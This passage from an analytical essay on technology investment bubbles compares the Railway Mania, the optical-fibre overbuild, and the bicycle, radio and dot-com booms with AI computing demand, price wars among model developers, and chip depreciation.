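Marks's memo is a good answer to the charge that people discovered these errors only in hindsight, because he identified the right difficulty before the peak. But he also admitted to a "negative bias", and a pessimist who happens to write at the right time can look wiser than he was. Fama's complaint about remembered warnings therefore applies to the memo.

Less successful warnings used the same reasoning. In 2024 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Quartz that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have enough AI chips by the end of that year. He compared Nvidia with Cisco, which had sold networking equipment to the companies building the internet and whose shares later collapsed, and expected Nvidia's shares to fall within 12 to 18 months. His forecast was a careful inference about demand, and he did not doubt that AI worked.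 Nvidia's market value nonetheless passed $5 trillion in October 2025.

An investor in 2000 could see that a price depended on an unsupported guess, but not whether the guess would prove wrong. Goldfarb and Kirsch call the dot-coms' future profits "unknowable". They also point out that a well-informed belief can be wrong and a crazy one right. The fourth premise is only that the inferences were wrong. If those inferences were reasonable when investors made them, Goldfarb and Kirsch would call the result a "boom and bust" and reserve the word "bubble" for cases in which investors were fooled.

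### Whether everyone has to make the same mistake

Marks did not share the error, and some buyers of internet shares knew that prices were too high but hoped to sell before they fell. Those who believed in the prices may not have agreed with one another either. In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether broadcasters, makers of radio sets or makers of broadcasting equipment would earn the profits from radio. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that this kind of uncertainty leads different investors to believe different stories and raises prices across the whole sector.

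Suppose everyone agrees that the future profits from radio are worth $30 million today. One group of investors is sure that broadcasters will get all of it, another that set makers will, and a third that equipment makers will. If each group pays what its forecast justifies, the three kinds of company sell for $90 million altogether. At least two of the groups are wrong, though nobody has misjudged radio or the size of its market. Once it is clear who will get the profits, $60 million of market value disappears. Prices can rise this far only if investors who doubt a company's prospects avoid its shares instead of betting against them. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, because investors' errors can differ as long as they all push prices up.

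It is harder to show that the bubble burst because investors corrected these errors. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. The internet did not become less useful in those nine months, so investors must have changed their minds about something else. They may have revised their views on demand or timing, but they may also have begun to require a higher return, which reduces the present value of distant profits most. If the required return rises from 10% to 12%, the present value of $100 due in 15 years falls by 24%, while that of $100 due in two years falls by less than 4%. Internet shares would have fallen furthest in either case, because the companies' profits lay far in the future. The argument also does not explain why so many people changed their minds in the spring of 2000 rather than a year earlier or later.

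### Why some technologies have bubbles and others do not

A list of famous bubbles can't show what causes them, because the same conditions may have been present where no bubble formed. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore began with technologies instead of bubbles. They chose 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from research on long waves, the theory that economies speed up and slow down over decades as important inventions spread. For each one, they studied how companies tried to make money from it, what newspapers wrote about it, and what happened to share prices where they could find or reconstruct the figures.

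Some important technologies caused no speculation at all. In Goldfarb and Kirsch's comparison of four cases, radio had a boom and bust, television and the telephone had milder ones, and insulin had none, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. They conclude that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about how companies will make money from the technology, and which ones will.
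- "Pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on the technology and whose shares people can buy.
- A story that focuses investors' attention and hopes on the technology. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 companies connected with aviation sold shares to the public.
- Novice investors, who are more likely to think they understand a business because they understand its product.

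Only part of this argument concerns the technology. In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb warns people to be careful about investing in something just because they use it or can see that it will be useful. Novices were common in the dot-com years. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments between 1990 and 1994 and 40% in 2000.

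These findings are partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble as a boom and bust with many novice investors and a recognisable story. A fairer test is whether the four conditions predict booms and busts of any kind. Goldfarb and Kirsch applied the framework, unaltered, to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. They also discuss technologies that did not have bubbles although the framework predicted them, and they present the conditions as raising the odds of a bubble, not guaranteeing one.

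The comparison of Cleveland and London is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that misjudging a technology is enough to cause a bubble. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit Cleveland's main square with twelve electric arc lamps. It was unclear in both cities whether the profits would come from selling lamps or electricity, and nobody had yet invented the electricity meter. But in Cleveland, rich local businessmen who knew Brush bought shares in his company and mostly kept them, and the city, unlike London, had no bubble.

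The London stock exchange would list any company whose shares had a market. Buyers had up to two weeks to pay, so they could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. British electrical companies with a combined authorised capital of £9 million registered in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the shares of Anglo-American Brush, which had the British rights to the lamps, lost £600,000 of their value in three days. The same invention produced a bubble only where strangers could easily trade the shares, though two cities are a small sample, and Cleveland's investors may also have judged the business better because they knew the inventor.

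Generative AI meets most of the four conditions. Investors disagree about whether chipmakers, data-centre owners or model developers will keep the profits, and hundreds of millions of people have used the product. A direct way to invest in a model developer came late, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The evidence on novices is thinner. David Godes, a business professor, told Quartz that his Harvard class of more than 100 shrank to about 80 in 2000 as students left for dot-coms, but that his students in 2024 were staying enrolled. He thought this was partly because AI was too technical for most business students. His account is about would-be founders early in the boom, so it is weak evidence of who was buying AI shares in 2026.

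### The view that a useful technology is not a bubble

Some people deny that a technology can be both transformative and a bubble. Jamie Dimon contrasted AI with the internet bubble in February 2024, saying, "This is not hype." The technology writer Miessler (2025) defends this view more fully in *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*. He defines a bubble as a false belief that attracts a great deal of investment and will soon prove wrong. In the dot-com years, he writes, the false belief was that a struggling business could get rich instantly by moving to the internet. Most people had dropped a similar belief about chatbots by 2024. The remaining belief is that AI will transform business and work, and because he thinks this is true, he concludes that AI is not a bubble.

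In Miessler's account of the dot-com years, investors were right about the internet but wrong about the money, which is close to the argument he is resisting. When he looks for the false belief about AI, he focuses on what the technology will do and pays much less attention to the price of AI shares. He accepts that many investors will lose money, and concedes that critics have a good point when they say he made up his own definition.

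Miessler's forecast is also compatible with a crash. He expects AI to displace tens or hundreds of millions of office workers and other professionals within three to ten years. At a required return of 10%, a share priced for profits in three years would lose almost half its value if those profits took ten years to arrive, which is still within his forecast.

A more promising defence of AI share prices is that investors have judged demand and timing correctly. In the podcast episode *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky called AI one of the largest capital-spending bubbles in history, despite its potential to transform the economy. The host, Derek Thompson, had once agreed, but by March 2026 he was having doubts because businesses were adopting AI agents quickly and the revenue was growing.

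## Misjudging demand: railways, optical fibre and AI computing

Mistakes about demand are easiest to measure in industries that must build before they can sell. Railway companies must lay track, and telecommunications companies must bury cable, long before most of their customers arrive. British railways in the 1840s and American optical fibre networks in the late 1990s did attract customers, but got far less business than investors had expected.

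### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

Shares in Britain's established railways rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845, then fell 58% by the end of 1850. The rise encouraged promoters to propose hundreds of new lines. A railway needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved 805 miles of track in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in service in 1845.

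The mathematician Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts railway construction spending at about £44 million in the peak year of 1847. That was 7% of Britain's yearly output and more than twice what the country spent on its military. Nearly all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors put down a small deposit on each share and paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, as the work went on. Spending therefore peaked two years after share prices did.

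Investors also had professional forecasts. Companies seeking Parliament's approval hired "traffic takers", who worked roughly like this:

1. Post observers beside the existing roads, day and night, usually for two weeks.
2. Count the stagecoach passengers travelling in the direction of the planned railway, and double the number, because a faster and cheaper service would attract more people.
3. Add the goods already moving along the road, without any increase.
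4. Multiply by the railway's prices to get its yearly revenue.

These forecasts were almost exactly right for the lines that Parliament approved in the 1830s. Odlyzko thinks this was luck, because several errors in the method cancelled out.

For the lines approved in 1845, the traffic takers' figures implied a profit of about 7% a year on the money invested. Many shareholders hoped for 10%, which a few of the best lines already paid, because they believed that railways always attracted more traffic than forecast. The lines that became the Midland Railway did carry far more passengers than expected, 1.81 million in 1845 compared with a forecast of 551,000 a year. But many passengers made short trips or bought cheap tickets, so across the industry revenue was only about as high as forecast.

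### A sum that investors could have done

Odlyzko calculates the revenue the railway industry would have needed to satisfy its shareholders. Plans at the height of the boom implied that investors would have put between £200 million and £400 million into railways by about 1850. A 10% return on that would be £20 million to £40 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways would need to take in £30 million to £60 million a year, compared with the £6 million they took in in 1845.

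Public figures suggested that this was impossible. The government taxed stagecoaches according to their seats and routes, so it knew how many passengers they could carry. George Porter, a government statistician, published the total for 1834. It came to 597 million seat-miles, where one seat-mile is one seat travelling one mile, and about 60% of the seats were full. Applying the traffic takers' own method to the whole country gives:

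597 million × 0.6 × 2 = about 717 million passenger-miles

At two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passenger fares come to about £6 million a year. Odlyzko adds £3 million for goods, for a total of £9 million. Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines added up to at least £24 million, probably because they had counted the same travellers once for each competing line. The promoters of a line to Harrogate, for example, expected £20,000 a year, but it took in £10,557 because three lines served the town by then.

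The coach figures were not a good forecast either, mainly because the traffic takers' method left out economic growth. British railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, well above £9 million. Odlyzko also knows in hindsight which of the many published figures mattered. But the gap between £9 million and £30 million was wide enough to show that something was wrong, and actual revenue was less than half of the smaller sum that shareholders needed.

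### Why the reckoning took years

Critics of the railway mania did not make this calculation. The Times and The Economist warned that railway building would drain money from the rest of the economy, but they assumed that the finished lines would be profitable. In 1846, to save its committees time, Parliament stopped requiring evidence about traffic, and promoters soon stopped hiring the traffic takers who had gathered it.

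Investors could not see weak demand in a railway's revenue until the line opened. Between 1845 and 1848 the network more than doubled in length, but revenue rose by only about 60%, so revenue per mile fell from £2,499 to £1,833. Shareholders of the York and North Midland Railway, in which the Brontës had invested, set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong. It found that the lines approved before 1845 were earning 7.65% a year, those approved in 1845 4.15%, and those approved in 1846 0.07%. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares, which had cost £50 when first issued and had once reached £120, were down to £20.

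The disappointing revenue better explains why railway shares stayed low than why they first fell. Shares in established railways had already fallen 18.5% by the end of November 1845, before most of the new lines existed. That fall coincided with a potato blight and a poor harvest, and a banking crisis followed in 1847.

The demand did come eventually. In 1846 James Morrison, a merchant and member of Parliament, predicted that within 20 or 30 years railways might earn £28 million a year on £560 million of investment. Investment reached that level in 1872 and profit in 1875. Shareholders had been counting on profits of that size by about 1850. If they required a return of 5%, which was normal for shares at the time, a profit that arrived 25 years late was worth 70% less to them.

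### A railway mania that paid

British investors had been through a smaller railway mania in the 1830s. Share prices rose steeply in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, but the building continued. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, investors in a large group of railways, excluding the three best lines, had paid £18.0 million by January 1840 for shares that were then worth £14.9 million. Four years later, most of the railways looked like good investments.

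The London and South Western Railway did better than most. In June 1835 its shareholders had paid £10 on each share but could sell it for only £5.50. Someone who started with one share, paid every call and bought a full allotment of each new issue would have put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. By then, established railways as a group were paying more than 4% a year on the original investment, and the figure was rising, while government bonds paid about 3%.

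The railway mania of the 1830s had most of the features that people associate with a bubble, including wild promises, a new technology and a crash, but the fall in prices did not last. Engineers underestimated construction costs in both the 1830s and the 1840s, by about half in the 1830s. The clearest difference was in the revenue forecasts, which were right for the 1830s lines but much too high for the 1840s lines. Because the technology was the same in both cases, this is some of the best evidence that misjudged demand can turn a boom into a lasting loss. But these are only two cases, and the earlier companies also had first choice of the busiest routes.

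The first railway mania helped to cause the second. Shareholders who had held on through the bad years of the late 1830s had done well, so when prices fell in 1845, investors had a recent and persuasive reason not to sell.

### Campbell's case that railway shares were fairly priced

In *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, Campbell (2010) disputes the idea that investors in the 1840s were collectively deluded. Campbell collected weekly share prices and dividends from 1843 to 1850 for the established railways and for the 20 largest companies in other industries, such as banks, docks and canals. For each of the 417 weeks, Campbell calculated how share prices varied with dividends, risk and company size, then checked whether railway shares cost more than those factors could explain.

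Judged only by the dividends that companies were paying at the time, railway shares looked too expensive in 31 to 110 of the weeks studied, depending on the calculation. But dividends were rising, from an average of 4.3% of the original investment in early 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847. When Campbell included the changes in dividends over the following two years, the apparent overpricing disappeared completely. Campbell concludes that the Railway Mania was not a bubble in the economic sense, and that shares fell because dividends later dropped unexpectedly, to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

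If a company pays a steady dividend forever and investors require a return of 5%, dividends after the first two years make up 91% of the share's value. When Campbell included five years of later dividends, railways again looked overpriced in 9 to 17 weeks. Investors seem to have predicted the next two years well but later years badly.

Campbell's sample also leaves out the new companies, where much of the speculation took place. And because Campbell compares railway shares with other shares, the method could not detect a bubble that had raised all prices together. Odlyzko's calculations show that the industry as a whole could not have met its shareholders' hopes, but they can't show what the buyer of a particular share believed or whether that buyer paid too much.

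Campbell therefore gives strong evidence that investors did not ignore dividends, and Odlyzko gives strong evidence that their long-term expectations were unachievable. These findings are compatible because investors could have priced established railways sensibly on a forecast that was wrong, as we would expect if the argument about misjudged implications is correct. Neither study shows that people bought railway shares mainly to resell them, so the episode is better evidence about why prices collapse than about whether there was a bubble.

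### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. In the late 1990s companies laid huge amounts of it across the United States, partly because of the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This claim was associated with WorldCom and its internet division, UUNet.

The claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days implied growth of 2^3.65, or about 12.6 times, a year, since a year contains 3.65 such periods. Over four years that compounds to nearly 25,000 times, against about 16 times at the actual rate of one doubling a year. Anyone who used the claim to plan a network in 1997 would have expected about 1,550 times the actual traffic by 2001.

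The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had once been close to the truth. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998), estimated that traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, then slowed in 1997 to about a doubling a year. According to a press article written after the crash, the 100-day figure was first formally mentioned in a 1997 paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. A US Department of Commerce report repeated it in April 1998. UUNet's executives often seem to have been describing the capacity of their own network, as Odlyzko (2010) pointed out, but other people applied the figure to all internet traffic.

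Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started from the traffic of late 1994, the last year with good public data, and supposed that it had doubled every three months until the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that received at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

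Many engineers already knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed. Newcomers from small companies had often accepted the figure, because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large networks had not, but they kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because the claim helped them win bigger budgets. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko, who then worked for the telephone company AT&T, told its internet division that traffic was only doubling each year. Many people at the meeting were disappointed, even though the division's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant it was gaining customers from its rivals.

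### Why so much fibre stayed dark

Engineers call fibre "dark" or "unlit" until someone attaches the equipment it needs to carry data. According to widely quoted estimates from the early 2000s, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use. The table shows how the excess built up between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The first four figures come from *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) and from Odlyzko (2003). The estimate of actual internet traffic comes from University of Minnesota slides.

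| United States, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| Length of long-distance fibre | 5 |
| Data that one fibre could carry | 100 |
| Data that all the fibre could carry | 500 |
| Demand for long-distance transmission | 4 |
| Internet traffic alone | 16 |
| Internet traffic if it had doubled every 100 days | 25,000 |

Total demand grew more slowly than internet traffic, presumably because it also included telephone calls and companies' private lines.

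If equipment had not improved after 1997, five times as much fibre would have been only slightly more than four times the demand required. Most of the excess came from wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down the same fibre at once, each carrying its own data. As this technique improved, networks needed less fibre to carry the same traffic. By late 2002, all the traffic on America's internet backbone, the long-distance part of the network, averaged about 300 billion bits a second. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* notes that a single fibre carrying 80 colours could handle more than twice as much. A real network needs extra capacity for multiple routes and busy hours, but not hundreds of times its average traffic.

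If WorldCom's figure had been right, 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. In 2000 James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, cited the rapid doubling as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand. Investors who believed in this doubling had a logical reason to keep building, even as each fibre became able to carry more.

A company that forecast demand correctly could still fail if its rivals overestimated it. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year, while much of the industry talked of tenfold growth. According to Odlyzko, the higher figure inspired competitors to enter its market, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million.

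Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, write that the telecommunications crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. This plausibly explains why the shares fell so far, but not why they fell when they did. Coffman and Odlyzko had published their estimate of the true growth rate of traffic in October 1998, and the Nasdaq rose for another 17 months.

### Whether AI companies are making the same mistake

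The most obvious difference between AI computing and optical fibre is that people are using the AI computing. Google said that it processed 9.7 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write, in April 2024, and 480 trillion in April 2025. That is about 50 times as many, a faster rise than WorldCom claimed for internet traffic, and Google was counting its own traffic. By October 2025 its monthly figure had passed 1.3 quadrillion, an annual growth rate of about sevenfold since April. Extrapolating from the first year's growth would have repeated the mistake of those who extrapolated from the growth of internet traffic in 1995 and 1996.

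Tokens are also an imperfect measure of demand, much as passenger numbers were for railways. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so one question can use many times more tokens than before without the answer being worth more to the person who asked.

Capacity has stayed scarce for longer than Gil Luria forecast. In October 2025 Microsoft still expected to be short of data-centre capacity until at least mid-2026. The memory-chip shortage that Sarkar and Wells linked to Micron's rise also points to scarcity. Some AI chips have sat idle, but for a different reason from dark fibre. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough electricity.

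A shortage can be followed by excess capacity. Internet companies were also short of capacity in 1997, and the engineers who replied to Odlyzko said the rush to fix that shortage made the doubling claim more believable. Data on utilisation, the share of time chips spend doing useful work, would be a better guide, but cloud companies seldom publish it. Outsiders must mostly rely on statements from companies that benefit when investors believe demand is strong.

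The closest parallel with fibre is that each task needs less and less computing. Google estimated in 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year. If that had applied to all of Google's AI work, 50 times as many tokens would have needed only about one and a half times as much energy. The two figures cover different products, so this only illustrates how use can grow quickly while the need for equipment grows slowly.

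Investors reacted to this possibility on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap chatbot set off the fall in Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the underlying model used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. If good models needed so few chips, Nvidia might sell far fewer than investors had assumed. Its market value fell by $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. As with fibre, an advance in the technology had hurt a company selling the equipment.

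Others replied that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, so the fall was not the bubble bursting, and investors seem to have accepted this argument. But if each task needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks.

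Extra fibre capacity did not always make demand grow faster for long. In December 1998 the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual rate of nearly doubling each year. This is only one network, and demand for AI computing may respond differently to new capacity, because a program, unlike a person reading web pages, can use as much computing as its owner will pay for.

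AI has no visible false statistic like WorldCom's. WorldCom's figure described traffic that already existed, so an engineer with access to a large network could have quickly disproved it. The uncertain figures in AI are forecasts of the demand for computing in several years' time and of how much computing each task will then need. If efficiency improves another 33-fold, people will have to use AI 33 times as much to keep today's chips as busy as they are now.

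## Misjudging who profits and how long the equipment lasts

Even if people use AI enough to keep every chip busy, the companies selling it may earn little. Most of the value of a new technology usually goes to its users, or to companies that copy it. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went mostly to consumers.

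### How use can multiply while profit shrinks

Suppose one company invents a device that costs $60 to make and sells a million of them a year at $100 each. Its profit attracts nine competitors with similar devices. The price falls to $63, and ten times as many people buy one.

| | One company | Ten equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $63 |
| Cost of making one | $60 | $60 |
| Devices sold by all companies | 1 million | 10 million |
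| Customers' total spending | $100 million | $630 million |
| Profit of all companies | $40 million | $30 million |
| Profit of the inventor | $40 million | $3 million |

Customers spend more than six times as much as before, but the inventor's profit has fallen by 92%. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, its market value drops from $800 million to $60 million. Even investors who forecast demand perfectly could have lost most of their money by assuming that the margin, the gap between price and cost, would last.

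Harford mentions an old name for this error, the "alchemist's fallacy". Someone who learns to turn lead into gold expects to get rich, but once everyone can do it, gold is cheap. A company can keep its margin if it has a strong patent, controls something scarce or has customers who would find it expensive to leave.

Share prices in a bubble seem to take too little account of competition. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied more than a million patents and found that during bubbles an invention raises its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' shares hardly move, although the invention hurts their profits. They suggest that this happens because investors disagree about which companies will succeed, as in the radio example, where each group of investors paid for a different winner.

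### The British bicycle boom

In the early 1890s the air-filled tyre, the diamond-shaped frame and better steel tubes made bicycles much more comfortable. By 1896 about 1.5 million of Britain's 35 million people were cycling. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, collected the share prices of 143 companies that made bicycles, tyres or tubes. An index of these shares rose 262% between January and May 1896, then lost 76% of its peak value by the end of 1898. In a later version of the index, in Quinn and Turner's *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?* (2025), shares rose 184% and then fell 73%.

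Investors had some reason to be excited. In May 1896, the next dividend averaged 18% of a share's face value, although one promoter, E. T. Hooley, had probably exaggerated the industry's success by paying one company's 100% dividend with his own money. These returns attracted competitors. Promoters set up 601 new cycle companies between January 1896 and June 1897, and American manufacturers were competing for the same customers. Average dividends fell to between 2% and 3% in 1898 and to 1.4% in 1899.

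Quinn calculated how fast dividends would have had to grow to justify the share prices, and compared this with what the companies later paid. Investors were too cautious until May 1896 and generally too hopeful after that. If they required a return of about 6.4% a year, share prices that May implied dividend growth 89 percentage points higher than the actual growth over the next two years. The railway investors in Campbell's study did better on this measure.

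Cycling also went out of fashion, adding to the problems caused by competition. British manufacturers were reluctant to sell cheaper models, and the survivors did not recover until after 1906, when they began to cut prices. Of 141 actively traded companies, 113 had ceased to exist by 1910, so most of these shares could never regain their peak. Several of the lasting successes came from other products, such as Rover's cars and Triumph's motorcycles.

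People who knew the bicycle trade seem to have judged it better than outsiders did. Quinn and Turner examined the shareholder lists of 25 cycle companies and found that directors and people who made or sold bicycles cut their holdings as prices fell. Gentlemen of independent means who lived near a stock exchange ended up with more of the shares.

### Radio Corporation of America

Americans took to radio even faster than the British had taken to bicycles. According to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*, the number of radio stations in the United States rose from 5 to 556 between 1921 and 1923, and yearly sales of radio equipment grew from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929. Shares in Kolster Radio, which made radios, rose from $10 in 1927 to $95 in 1929. By 1930 they were worth less than a dollar and the company was bankrupt.

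RCA was a much stronger business. It owned NBC, the leading broadcaster, and later helped develop television. Its shares still fell 98% between September 1929 and May 1932 and took until the 1960s to recover. Time magazine reported in 1937 that RCA's quarterly profit had risen by about 80% in a year, to almost $2 million, yet the shares were around $8, 93% below their peak.

Investors' misjudgment of radio explains only part of RCA's fall. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 89% in the same crash, as the country entered the Great Depression. But $100 invested in the Dow at the peak was worth about $11 at the bottom, compared with about $2 for the same investment in RCA.

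In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) studied how investors valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, partly because the inventions were better, and these higher valuations helped drive up share prices before 1929. If the crash had been a correction of exaggerated hopes for inventions, the value of patents should have fallen by more than the value of factories and machines, but Nicholas found no significant difference. This is good evidence against the idea that the 1929 crash happened because investors had misjudged new technology, though RCA may have been an exception.

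After the crash, the economist Irving Fisher argued in *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930) that investors had been right to expect higher earnings, because American industry was applying science and invention as never before. Companies did build up many influential patents during the recovery. But Nicholas found that for most of the 1930s, high-technology companies' shares did not significantly outperform those of low-technology companies.

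### Amazon and Cisco after 2000

Amazon's shares fell 94% from their December 1999 high, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz, even though the business was doing well. In *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (2001), Amazon's founder reported that annual sales had grown from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion and that fourth-quarter operating losses had shrunk from 26% of sales to 6%. The shares did not pass their old closing high until 23 October 2009, according to CNNMoney's *Amazon shares close at record high* (2009). Someone who bought at the peak had to wait almost ten years to break even, despite having picked one of the few great winners of internet shopping.

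In March 2000, Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, worth more than $500 billion. By October 2002, it was worth about $60 billion. Its share price took nearly 26 years to return to its 2000 high, in December 2025, according to Estrada (2026) in *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*. Sherwood News noted that the company was still worth about $250 billion less than at its peak because it had bought back so many of its shares.

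Despite competition, Cisco's profits had quadrupled since 1999 and its profit per share had grown eightfold, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025). Investors in 2000 had simply paid too much for the shares, which sold for more than 200 times yearly profit. With eight times the profit per share and the same share price, that ratio fell to roughly 25. Investors had chosen the right company in the right industry, but they had paid for several decades of growth in advance. At a required return of 10%, $100 that arrives in 26 years is worth about $8 today.

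Amazon and Cisco are famous because they survived, so they make recovery from a bubble look better than it usually is. Most of the cycle companies and dot-coms that closed left their shareholders with no investment that could recover.

### The AI price war of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheap model, on 26 June 2026. It charged $1 for every million tokens a customer sent to the model and $6 for every million it generated. On 30 July it cut both prices by 80%. In September it replaced Luna with a newer version priced at 10 cents and 50 cents, so prices fell by at least 90% in under three months. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists a series of similar cuts by the two companies, each apparently responding to the other. On 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other.

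Open-weight models added to the pressure. Their developers publish the numbers that make them work, so any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one at 14 cents and 28 cents per million tokens. Woolf points out that without the 80% cut, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Switching is also easy, because a programmer can often try a competitor's model by changing one setting.

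Data from Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models, show a pattern similar to the table's. By October the average price of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level, but total spending had risen, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, told Fortune that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI. Kharazian says in Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that optimistic investors expect better models to command higher prices, which is "not how normal technology makes it to market".

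A lower price does not necessarily mean a thinner margin, however. OpenAI attributed its July cuts to greater efficiency, and The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* repeats the company's estimate that a task costing $1 on the leading models of a year earlier cost about 6 cents on Luna. If the price of a task falls from $1 to 20 cents and the cost of doing it falls from 50 cents to 10, the developer still keeps half the price as profit. But it now earns 10 cents per task instead of 50, so it must sell five times as many tasks to make the same profit.

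Anthropic's filing for its share sale is some of the best evidence that a model developer can make money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, notes that revenue had overtaken computing costs. Both results are from before most of the price cuts, so they don't show how well profits held up afterwards.

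### Who loses when AI gets cheaper

Investors also have to decide which existing companies a new technology will hurt. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal and other office work, and in early February shares in software and information companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16% in one day. Shareholders feared that customers would use AI for work they had been paying software companies to do.

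This differs from Haddad and colleagues' data, in which competitors' shares usually barely react. In that respect, investors in early 2026 were taking competition more seriously than investors in earlier bubbles. But model developers won't necessarily gain what the software companies lose. If several developers can offer the same service, a law firm that cancels its old software may keep most of the savings.

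### The case that the leading developers will keep their profits

Training a leading model is expensive, and the cost is the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A developer with more customers can spread that cost among them, charge less and still make a profit. OpenAI describes a cycle in which cheaper AI brings in more users, whose payments fund more computing and better models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* argues that the leading developers can use their infrastructure as a "moat", or barrier to competitors, as long as they keep improving it. Anthropic alone had promised to buy about $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and few newcomers could match that.

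Scarce computing could also protect prices. When every data centre is full, a competitor with a cheaper model cannot serve many new customers, so established developers have less reason to cut prices. Yet the price war began while chips and electricity were still in short supply. Open-weight models also weaken the argument about scale, because a company that runs one does not have to pay for its training. And if much more computing becomes available, a developer that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth will have to pay for it even as the prices it charges fall.

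The evidence so far supports neither a lasting monopoly nor a complete loss of profits. Costs have fallen along with prices, and customers have been willing to pay extra for the best models. The share prices of AI companies depend on whether both trends continue for many years, which a few months of price cuts cannot show.

### What a shorter chip life does to profits

Railway tracks and optical fibres can last for decades, but companies expect AI chips to last about three to six years. A chip that still works by then can be worth little, because newer chips do the same job with less electricity.

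Accountants treat chips like the bakery's ovens, and call the yearly charge depreciation. In the simplest method:

Yearly depreciation = cost / expected life

If a company spends $60 billion on chips and expects them to last six years, it records $10 billion of depreciation a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records $20 billion a year. A company that earns $30 billion a year before depreciation would therefore report a profit of $20 billion under the six-year assumption and $10 billion under the three-year one.

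The accounting choice doesn't affect cash, because the company has already paid for the chips. But the company can lose money if the chips stop producing income sooner than investors expected. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and brings in $8,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. At a required return of 10%, six years of that income are worth about $34,800 today, so the chip is a good investment. If the income lasts only three years, it is worth about $19,900 today, a third less than the buyer paid.

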